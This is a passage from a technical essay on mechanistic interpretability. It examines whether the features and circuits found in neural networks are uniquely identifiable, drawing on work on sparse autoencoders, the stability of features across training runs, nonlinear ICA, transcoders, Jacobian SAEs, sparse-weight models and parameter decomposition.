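### What linear mappings restore

With linear maps, the fit depends on the network again. The most flexible map had nearly perfect IIA throughout the 410-million-parameter model's training, and even before training began. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance and approached perfection only in the fully trained model, as we would expect from a test that detects something the model has learned.

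However, restricting the search to linear maps depends on the assumption that features are linear. If a network stores a variable in a curved arrangement of activations, a linear map may miss it, and a map flexible enough to find it may also find variables the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They think researchers should decide case by case, and they admit that they cannot formally justify their intuition that the linear results are more informative.

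A linear change of coordinates can also make a feature appear to have an effect it doesn't have. Suppose a layer has a coordinate g for the gender of a sentence's subject, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and no later layer uses it. A second coordinate n controls the verb, which is singular when n is negative and plural when n is positive. For both "the man" and "the woman", n is −1. Now suppose we describe the layer by g and m = n − 3g instead, which is a reversible linear change. For "the man", m = −1 + 3 = 2. If we change g to 1, the value for "the woman", and keep m at 2, then n = m + 3g = 5, and the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb only because we held m fixed instead of n.

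In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this effect in real language models. Using a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates, they trained an intervention on Pythia-1b that used the subject's gender to control whether the verb was singular or plural. They found a more worrying case in Llama-3.1-8B, where researchers had previously looked for a "carry the one" feature in two-digit addition. A rotation alone couldn't align such a feature with the model, but a rotation followed by the linear change could. Removing the two dimensions found this way lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model may have compensated for the loss, but the result suggests that addition hardly depends on the supposed feature. They also proved that rotations alone can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

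### Whether an explanation must be unique

Rival descriptions sometimes capture the same mechanism, even in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined circuits whose edges differed because they were found on different groups of inputs for the same task. These circuits also worked on each other's inputs and used interchangeable internal representations, so the structural differences didn't reflect separate mechanisms.

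*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found a more serious disagreement among circuits for indirect object identification in the language model GPT-2 small. It searched for circuits using thousands of combinations of settings taken from published work. Each circuit led to a short statement about where the behaviour occurs and how widely it is spread, and these statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of settings. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the next most common to the late layers. The circuits also agreed in function hardly more than chance would predict, with a score of 0.015 where 1 is perfect agreement.

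Some of this instability comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. About a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 edges, which may be too few to capture the behaviour well. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only their location, the statements differed for 27.1% of pairs. That is still high for a claim as coarse as "early", "middle" or "late", though the figure comes from one model and one task.

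Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a somewhat larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contain 3,209 perfect circuits. The whole network must have at least as many, because we can attach each one to the complete set of earlier layers. These results address another objection, that tiny networks are unrepresentative.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a second circuit while penalising any overlap with the first. The two circuits they found had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name in every test sentence when all other edges were set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, about twice as many as we would expect from random sets of the same sizes. They also found a circuit with just three edges, and could still find a good alternative after excluding any one of the three.

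This shows that perfect performance doesn't identify a unique circuit in a real language model. It is weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally uses all these circuits in parallel. The search adjusts the set of edges until the circuit performs the task, so it may assemble a working circuit from parts that the full model uses differently. Setting the other edges to zero also puts the model in a state that ordinary text may never produce.

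Stricter criteria, such as preferring the smallest circuit, could rule out some of the rival descriptions, but "smallest" has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as subset-minimal if removing any group of its components breaks it, and cardinally minimal if no circuit with fewer components works. Even the second criterion allows ties, and Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including by giving a causal reason for leaving out any component.

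A circuit should also be specific to the behaviour it explains, because one that isn't can be necessary for a task and still explain little about it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested specificity in five language models, using circuits made of whole components such as attention heads and blocks of neurons. Disabling one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as disabling the unrelated task's own circuit did, because the circuits consisted largely of the same blocks.

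Some researchers question whether we should expect a unique explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion using either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations of a network might be good enough if the aim is to predict or control it. But the details matter when the aim is to identify features. In our two-neuron network, both mappings predict the output for every ordinary input, but someone who edits h₂ believing it represents OR will get the wrong result.

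Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend a permissive view of when a network implements an algorithm. They accept that with unrestricted maps, a network implements every algorithm covered by the theorem, and compare this to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system can count as performing almost any computation. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation, because a good explanation should help us predict what the system will do in cases we haven't examined. For example, if a child compares pairs of pictures by judging each pair separately, the child should also manage with pairs of arrows if they can tell up from down.

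The non-linear maps had low IIA on a test of this kind, in which the researchers trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. The algorithm applies to any names, so a map that works only for the names in its training data is a poor account of how the model uses the algorithm.

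## Features as hidden causes of the activations or of the data

A sufficiently flexible mapping can turn activations into almost any variable, so researchers have to restrict what counts as a feature. The generative account does this by defining a feature as a hidden variable in the process that produced the activations. Researchers assume that this process has a simple form, then look for the hidden variables that best explain the observed activations. Neither the definition nor the search refers to upstream or downstream features, so the account would remove both the definitional and the procedural circularity if the activations determined a single set of hidden variables.

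Barez and colleagues write the usual assumption as

h = Dz + ε

This is the sparse sum from the first section plus a noise term ε. The columns of D are the features' directions, and z holds their coefficients, most of which are zero. Suppose the directions for "cat", "car" and "outdoors" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A picture with a coefficient of 2 for "car" and 1 for "outdoors" gives h = (0, 2) + (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 2.8). A researcher sees many lists like (0.6, 2.8) and has to work out both the directions and the coefficients.

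SAEs attempt exactly this. An SAE computes its coefficients as z = σ(Wh + b), where σ is a function that sets most of them to zero, and multiplies them by its own dictionary to get a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty for active entries, often the sum of the coefficients, and λ sets its weight. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients.

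### When a sparse code is unique

Even if we already have the right dictionary, infinitely many lists of coefficients produce the same activations when there are more features than dimensions. Requiring sparsity can reduce these to one. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* states the classical condition for uniqueness. If every set of 2k dictionary columns is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others, then at most one list with k or fewer nonzero coefficients produces the given activations.

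If two such codes z and z′ give the same activations, then D(z − z′) = 0. The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, and a weighted sum of 2k independent columns is zero only if every weight is zero, so z = z′. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest dependent set of columns, so the condition is that the spark exceeds 2k.

Take four directions in three dimensions:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 1), d₃ = (0, 1, 0), d₄ = (1, 0, 1)

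Any three of them are independent, but all four are not, because d₁ + d₂ = d₃ + d₄. The spark is therefore 4. If only one feature is active at a time, the code is unique because 4 is greater than 2. For example, (0, 2, 2) can only be 2d₂. If two features can be active, uniqueness is not guaranteed because 4 is not greater than 4, and (1, 1, 1) could be either d₁ + d₂ or d₃ + d₄. Both codes are exact and have two positive coefficients, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer one.

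Noise makes the problem harder, because two almost parallel directions are independent but difficult to tell apart. A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z and some small δ. Roughly, any features that could be active together must have nearly perpendicular directions. Checking this means going through every combination of entries. A dictionary of 4,096 entries with 40 active has more than 10⁹⁶ combinations, so Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use a weaker condition that covers only the combinations the SAE actually produces. Barez and colleagues think that strong overlap between directions is probably unavoidable in large language models. They describe one attempt to change the model instead, by fine-tuning it together with an SAE whose directions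 must stay perpendicular.

### Learning the dictionary as well

In practice, nobody has the right dictionary, so an SAE learns the directions and the coefficients together. A change in one can then compensate for a change in the other, much as M⁻¹ undid M in the first section. Sparsity rules out most of these changes, because mixing the features usually makes more coefficients nonzero.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem that gives conditions under which examples determine a dictionary. If a dictionary has m entries and each example uses at most k of them, a suitable set of k × C(m, k)² examples is enough, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. Any two such dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition and reproduce those examples exactly must be identical, apart from the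 order and scale of their entries.

With 16 entries and 3 active, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples. Typical data seem to require far fewer. Song and Muhamed's group tested TopK SAEs at this size on 50,000 random examples, and the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty reached only 0.63.

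Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare the true dictionary with dictionaries of other sizes. Assuming that the inputs include varied enough examples of every combination of features, they prove that no different dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer active entries at a time, and that a smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many. Their informal example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would be better.

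These uniqueness theorems assume exact reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve. Nelson and colleagues also prove that learning the same dictionary every time does not guarantee the same coefficients. For example, two SAEs could both learn all four directions and still activate different pairs of them for the activations (1, 1, 1).

### Hidden variables behind the data

Researchers can also look for the hidden variables that produced the data, such as the position and colour of each object in a photograph. If a network recovers these variables to do its task, they are natural candidates for its features, and their meaning doesn't depend on the network.

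The relevant mathematics is independent component analysis (ICA). *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) describes data as x = f(s), where s is a list of independent hidden variables and f is a smooth, invertible function. If f is linear, the data determine the hidden variables up to order and scale, provided at most one of them is normally distributed. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) notes that if f can be nonlinear, infinitely many other sets of independent variables fit the data equally well, and these are mixtures of the true ones.

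The problem arises with just two hidden variables. Suppose they are independent and each has a standard normal distribution, so that together they form a round cloud of points. Rotating every point around the centre by an angle that increases with its distance from the centre leaves the cloud's distribution unchanged, so the new coordinates are also independent and normal. But each new coordinate is a complicated mixture of the original two, and someone who sees only the data can't tell which pair produced them.

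Additional information can distinguish the true variables from the twisted ones. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) gives a time segment, a class label and an experimental condition as examples. Suppose that in a second condition, the first hidden variable varies twice as much as in the first. The cloud is now an oval, and the same twist would generally make its coordinates dependent, so the twisted variables would no longer fit both conditions. If the conditions differ enough, only the true variables fit all of them, up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, change of scale for each one.

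*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA* considers structural sparsity, an alternative that needs no labels. It restricts which hidden variables can influence which observed ones. Because this is an assumption about edges, identifying the variables again depends on a small graph. This dependence is harmless as long as the assumption is true, because the graph's edges lead to observed data rather than to other hidden variables. Proponents of structural sparsity acknowledge that the assumption has practical limits.

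Hidden variables in the data need not appear in a network's activations. But *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the activations of a network trained to classify data contain a linear projection Az of the hidden variables, along with a part that the classifier ignores. If the hidden variables are sparse and the true projection satisfies the spark condition, the learned projection A does too, so the variables can in principle be recovered from the activations. This gives some theoretical support for h = Dz, at least for networks and data that meet the assumptions.

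### Recovering features that researchers planted

Researchers can test whether SAEs recover the right features by constructing activations from directions they chose themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE and gave each the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

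When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the number of active entries across a batch of inputs rather than for each input, recovered 3 of the 3,200, yet its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and the other three SAEs recovered between 7% and 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and they recovered the most common features but missed almost all the rare ones.

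These failures happened because training found a different dictionary that reconstructed the activations fairly well, not because the codes were ambiguous. Random directions in 100 dimensions almost certainly have a spark of 101, well above the 40 that uniqueness requires for 20 active features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting values explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs.

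Nelson and colleagues tried to make SAEs more identifiable with three changes. They allowed negative coefficients, so one entry can cover both a direction and its opposite. They added a penalty for overlap between directions that are likely to be active together. They also replaced the SAE's single encoding step with five. The table compares pairs of SAEs trained separately on the same source of data. Direction similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched entries. Code overlap is the number of entries active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one.

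| Type of SAE | Planted features: direction similarity | Planted features: code overlap | Pythia-160M: direction similarity | Pythia-160M: code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

With all three changes, the SAEs were almost perfectly consistent on planted features but slightly less consistent than ordinary TopK SAEs on the language model. They also had the lowest reconstruction error on the language model, so Nelson and colleagues suspect a problem with training rather than with the encoder's design. Another possibility is that real activations don't fit h = Dz closely enough for the theory to apply.

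### Training the same SAE twice

Real networks have no list of true features to check against, but researchers can train an SAE several times from different random starting weights, or seeds, and compare the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the entries of two SAEs one to one to maximise their similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

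Two SAEs with about 33,000 entries, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries, trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Larger SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Many of the features that appeared in only one SAE were easy to describe, such as one that was active for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A feature that is easy to describe may therefore not appear in a second training run.

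Song and Muhamed's group is more optimistic. They want researchers to report consistency routinely, and they measure it by pairing the entries of two dictionaries and averaging the pairs' cosine similarities. TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries reached 0.80 on Pythia-160M. This contradicts Paulo and Belrose less than it seems to. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.8, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and Muhamed's group also used smaller dictionaries, compared only the decoder directions and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results. More common features were much more consistent, with average similarities ranging from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common.

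Separate training runs can disagree even when each has found the true features. Song and Muhamed's group trained SAEs with 160 entries on data that contained only 80 features. The entries that best matched the true directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to them, but separate runs had a similarity of only 0.77 with each other because each SAE used its spare entries differently.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but they explained 83% of the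 variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features also tended to concern surface details, such as particular fragments of words. But they weren't just noise, because the subspace of the activation space containing them stayed largely the same from run to run, even though their individual directions changed.

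Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions. They chose 80 directions freely and placed the other 20 in a single plane. The first 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The spark condition explains the difference, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The spark is therefore at most 3, and uniqueness fails once two features can be active together. The data determine the plane, but there are many ways to divide it into features.

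If this happens in a real network, the subspace is a better candidate for a feature than any one direction in it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature. Still, stability seems to reflect something about the trained model, since it largely disappeared for SAEs trained on a network with random weights.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers must also choose how many entries an SAE's dictionary should have. If networks had a fixed list of features, we might expect the entries to stop changing once the dictionary was large enough. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tests whether SAE features are canonical, meaning unique, complete and impossible to divide further.

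To test completeness, they moved entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Of the entries in a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in one with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries generally improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so it had missed some information entirely rather than describing it more coarsely.

To test whether features can be divided, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of the first. It split the "Albert Einstein" direction into entries for science, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. This suggests that large SAEs often learn combinations, but it isn't conclusive. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Albert Einstein" may also have a component of its own. Directions for related people could also share components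 even if the network represented each person as a single unit.

Peng and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in October 2026. According to their theory, an SAE that is too small should recover the most common features, and a larger one should keep these and add rarer ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two text embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger dictionaries. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, pairs of dictionaries shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gave at most 15% overlap and usually none.

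The theory also explains why some features seem to disappear. Earlier researchers had observed that a general feature in a small SAE often splits into more specific ones in a larger SAE. Peng and colleagues predicted that the general feature would return if the dictionary grew further, and found cases of this among features for geography, biological species and the beginnings of words.

These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. A larger dictionary contains more rare features, which are the least stable, so overall overlap can fall even while common features persist. However, the theory requires a suitable level of sparsity, and its tests used embedding models rather than the intermediate layers where researchers usually trace circuits. The theory also doesn't show whether a network uses the features that persist.

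### Features of the activations and features of the model

The main objection to the generative account, from the Apollo Research essay discussed in the first section, is that features of the activations may not be features of the model. This objection would apply even if every SAE produced the same dictionary.

Activations inherit patterns from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. Its activations will lie on a curve too. An SAE may then learn dictionary entries for many small segments of this curve, even though the network's computation doesn't depend on the curve.

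A network's own calculations can also leave by-products in its activations. Suppose that three neurons have the activations ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), and the next layer multiplies them by 1, 2 and 2 and adds the results. The total is x² for whole numbers from 0 to 3. For example, x = 3 gives 3 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 9. The rest of the network uses only this combination, which we can tell from the outgoing weights but not from the activations. Reading those weights is easy in a network this small, but it would be much harder if thousands of such calculations shared the same neurons.

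The training objective can also favour the wrong features. In the first section's example of blue and red shapes, an SAE learns whole objects although later layers read colour and shape separately. To calculate how strong this preference is, suppose the layer has one dimension each for blue, red, square and circle, so that a blue square gives (1, 0, 1, 0). SAEs usually give every dictionary entry a length of 1, so the entry for a blue square is about (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) and needs a coefficient of 1.41 to reproduce the activations.

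| Dictionary | Code for a blue square | Active entries | Sum of coefficients | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | blue 1, square 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole objects | blue square 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

If the penalty is λ times the sum of the coefficients, the training loss is 2λ for colours and shapes and 1.41λ for whole objects. The loss for whole objects is lower for every positive λ, so adjusting λ won't make the SAE prefer colours and shapes. A TopK SAE with k = 2 could reconstruct a blue square from either set of features. But if the layer also represented other things, using a single feature for the whole object would leave the second active feature free to represent them. Training with more seeds wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because every run could find the same four objects. Consistent results show that the activations and the training objective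 favour one set of features, but the network may use a different set.

Leask and colleagues give a version with three colours and three shapes, in which the features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. The dictionary needs six entries to represent colours and shapes separately, and nine to represent every whole object. A small SAE may therefore learn the properties that the network uses, while a larger one may replace them with combinations of colour and shape.

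The theorem of Peng and colleagues rules out any dictionary with fewer active entries than the true one, but it doesn't apply here because it requires richer data than this example provides. Every object here has exactly one colour and one shape, each at full strength. If the strengths varied independently, a faintly blue but clearly square object might give (0.3, 0, 0.9, 0), which no multiple of the blue square entry can reproduce. The dictionary of whole objects would then need many more entries or more than one active at a time. How serious the objection is for real networks therefore depends partly on how freely their features combine, which researchers have yet to establish.

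Neuroscientists face a similar gap between the information in a system and the information it uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite research on human vision in which an object's category was detectable in many parts of the visual system, but only some of these signals predicted how people categorised it. They recommend changing or removing the information to see whether later computations change as expected. Gerasimov and colleagues did something similar when they removed stable features, which made the model's predictions worse. But such a test can't always identify the network's units. Removing "blue square" would also change the output of a network that reads colour and shape separately, because it would remove both properties at once. Choosing between the two dictionaries still requires information about later layers,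 so identifying the features again depends on part of the circuit.

### Descriptions at several levels of detail

Features that don't match the network's own variables can still be useful. Suppose a researcher has twenty pictures of coloured shapes and knows how the network responds to each. The researcher could describe its behaviour with a list of twenty cases, with four kinds of object, or with two variables for colour and shape. All three descriptions can be accurate for these pictures. If the researcher can show that the network treats objects of the same kind alike, such as all blue squares, four tests can replace testing every picture. Programmers similarly test one example from each class of inputs that a program should handle in the same way.

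For some knowledge, a list of cases may be the best description. A network that has memorised celebrities' birthdays probably has no rule for deriving one birthday from another, so a separate feature for each person would be reasonable.

The variables of a network's actual algorithm can also be very hard to find. In one small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), researchers first described a layer as multiplying sines and cosines. This description was useful long before they knew how the layer did the multiplication. They initially suggested that it took the difference between two approximate squares, and later found that it approximated an integral.

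However, descriptions that agree on familiar inputs can differ in what they predict for new ones. If the network sees a green square for the first time, the list of four objects predicts nothing, while the description in terms of colour and shape predicts that the neuron for squares in the next layer will become active.

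## Choosing features and circuits together

Procedural circularity arises when researchers have to settle either the features or the circuits first. They can instead choose both together by giving each complete description of features and connections a single score and searching for the description that scores best.

### Scoring a whole description

A typical score has three terms:

L = D(y, ŷ) + αF + βC

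Here y is the network's output, and ŷ is the output computed using the description in place of the original activations or weights. D measures the difference between them, and for language models it is usually the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. F is the number of features active on a typical input, C is the number of connections, and α and β determine how much each counts. Lower scores are better, so D penalizes a very simple description that gets the outputs wrong.

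Suppose a network with two middle layers looks at one of the coloured shapes from the earlier example and names its colour and shape. We can describe each middle layer in terms of parts (colours and shapes) or wholes (kinds of object, such as "blue square"). Either choice reproduces the outputs exactly, so D is zero. If both layers have the same kind of feature, four edges connect them. If one has parts and the other has wholes, it takes eight, because each whole has two parts and each part belongs to two wholes. Connecting the second layer to the output words takes four edges from parts and eight from wholes. If α and β are both 1 and we leave out the edges from the pixels, the scores are:

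| First layer | Second layer | Active features | Edges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Parts | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Wholes | Wholes | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Wholes | Parts | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Parts | Wholes | 3 | 16 | 19 |

Parts in both layers score best. An SAE trained only on the activations would learn wholes instead. The connection term corrects this mistake unless its weight, β, is below 0.5, in which case wholes in both layers score better.

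Even with a good way to score descriptions, the search can miss the best one. Suppose we start with wholes in the first layer and parts in the second, then improve one layer at a time while holding the other fixed. If we update the first layer first, we switch it to parts and reach the best score, 12. If we update the second layer first, we switch it to wholes and reach 14. We are then stuck, because each layer's features are the best choice given the other's. Changing only the first layer would raise the score to 19, and changing only the second would raise it to 15.

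The procedure for matching neurons between networks can stop at a poor solution for the same reason. Starting from several descriptions helps, and so does changing both layers at once. Most of the methods below adjust everything together in small steps, which can also end at a poor solution. In a large network, nobody can list all the alternatives to check for a better one.

### Fitting features to the network's output

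The methods differ in which of the three terms they include. The simplest change to an ordinary SAE is to measure its errors at the network's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) replaces the activations of one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and runs the rest of the network, whose weights stay fixed. The SAE is trained to keep the output probabilities the same while using few active features. The result is still a dictionary of directions, but an error in the activations now matters only if it changes the output. The objective has no connection term, so later layers influence the features only through their effect on the output.

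The table compares three SAEs for a middle layer of GPT-2 small. The last column gives the increase in the model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations.

| What the SAE has to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

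Training SAEs to match the network's output more than halves the number of active features, but takes 2 to 3.5 times as long. SAEs trained only on the output also made the later layers' activations quite different from the original ones, and runs with different seeds found quite different features. Apparently, many sets of features can produce the same output through different computations. When Braun and colleagues also penalised changes in the later layers' activations, the features became similar from run to run, and most of the reduction in active features remained.

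Transcoders, including cross-layer ones, take more of the computation into account because they are trained to reproduce what a layer of neurons does to its input. Training usually penalises output errors and the number of active features, but not the number of edges. Researchers compute the edges afterwards, when they draw attribution graphs.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small on a task that researchers already understood fairly well. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones, and the boundary moves with the starting year. The transcoder had 589,824 features, with an average of 79 active, and reached a token accuracy of 59% after training on 100 million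 tokens.

The transcoder's features looked right in their activating examples, which often came just before larger numbers, but their effects matched the task less closely. One feature promoted numbers above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 1790. Another had an effect only for starting years between 6 and 14. The transcoder may have divided one general rule into many narrow cases, which the penalty on active features would encourage. However, Goodfire selected the features using only the prompt about 1711 and measured each one's effect separately, so a larger group might still together promote numbers above the starting year, whichever year it is.

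### Penalising connections

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, include the connection term explicitly. They train one SAE on the activations x entering a layer of neurons and another on the activations y leaving it, and minimise

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

The first two terms are the mean squared reconstruction errors. J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes, and Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output feature i changes as input feature j increases. Each SAE allows only k active features, so each token requires computing at most k² slopes. With k = 32 and two dictionaries of 32,000 entries, that is 1,024 slopes instead of about a billion.

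The result is a pair of dictionaries with few strong connections between them. On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, Farnik and colleagues greatly reduced the number of large slopes while making the reconstructions only slightly worse. Training a pair on the smallest model took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. A slope only describes small changes, so they also tested a larger one by lowering input features by 1 (a typical activation is 2.5). The slope predicted the resulting change almost exactly in 97.7% of cases. The method currently handles only one layer of neurons at a time, so it can't choose features for a whole circuit.

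Training a network with sparse weights applies the connection penalty to the network itself. Gao and colleagues, whose string-closing and bracket-counting circuits appeared earlier, train language models on Python code using the ordinary prediction loss. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The model's own neurons and channels serve as the circuit's nodes, so there is no separate dictionary that could misrepresent the model.

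Weight sparsity also means the residual stream's coordinates are no longer arbitrary, because mixing them with an invertible matrix would usually make the weights dense.

Gao and colleagues find the circuit for a task by searching for the smallest set of nodes that can still perform it when every other node is frozen at its average activation. Across 20 tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable dense models. Performance dropped severely when the researchers deleted only a circuit's nodes, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

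Sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times the computation of comparable dense models, according to a figure cited by Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. A sparse model is also a different network from the one that people usually want to explain. Gao and colleagues have begun to address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between them. They aim to switch between the models partway through a computation and still get the dense model's output, but their results are preliminary.

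### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an existing network into components that add up to the original. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which looks for components that are faithful to the network's weights and as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reported that this method took a lot of computation and was very sensitive to its settings, and proposed one that takes less computation.

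The method that needs less compute divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece reads the activations along one direction v and writes the result along another direction u. If v = (1, 0, −1), u = (2, 1) and the incoming activations are (3, 5, 1), the piece reads 3 − 1 = 2 and writes 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2). Each piece is therefore a very small circuit with one input feature and one output feature. To find which pieces are needed for a given input, the method weakens the others by random amounts or removes them, and checks whether the output stays the same.

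Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that random removal wasn't strict enough for language models. In their newer method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a second network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. The method then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is also between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Some values of r are random, and an adversary searches for others that damage the output as much as possible. The training loss has five terms:

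- the output error with random values of r
- the output error with the adversary's values
- the number of important pieces per token
- an extra penalty for pieces that are important on many tokens
- the difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights

The fourth term discourages a single rank-one piece from combining two unrelated jobs. It penalizes a piece that is important n times in a batch by roughly n log₂(1 + n). The penalty is about 4,480 for one piece that is important 500 times, but about 3,990 in total for two pieces that are important 250 times each, so separating the jobs reduces the loss. VPD has no penalty for connections between pieces.

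The adversary rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables. Suppose someone creates a separate component for every training text, tunes its weights to reproduce the network's output on that text, and marks it as important only there. This decomposition reproduces every output with only one component switched on at a time. But the adversary can also switch on some of the components for other texts, which would ruin the output.

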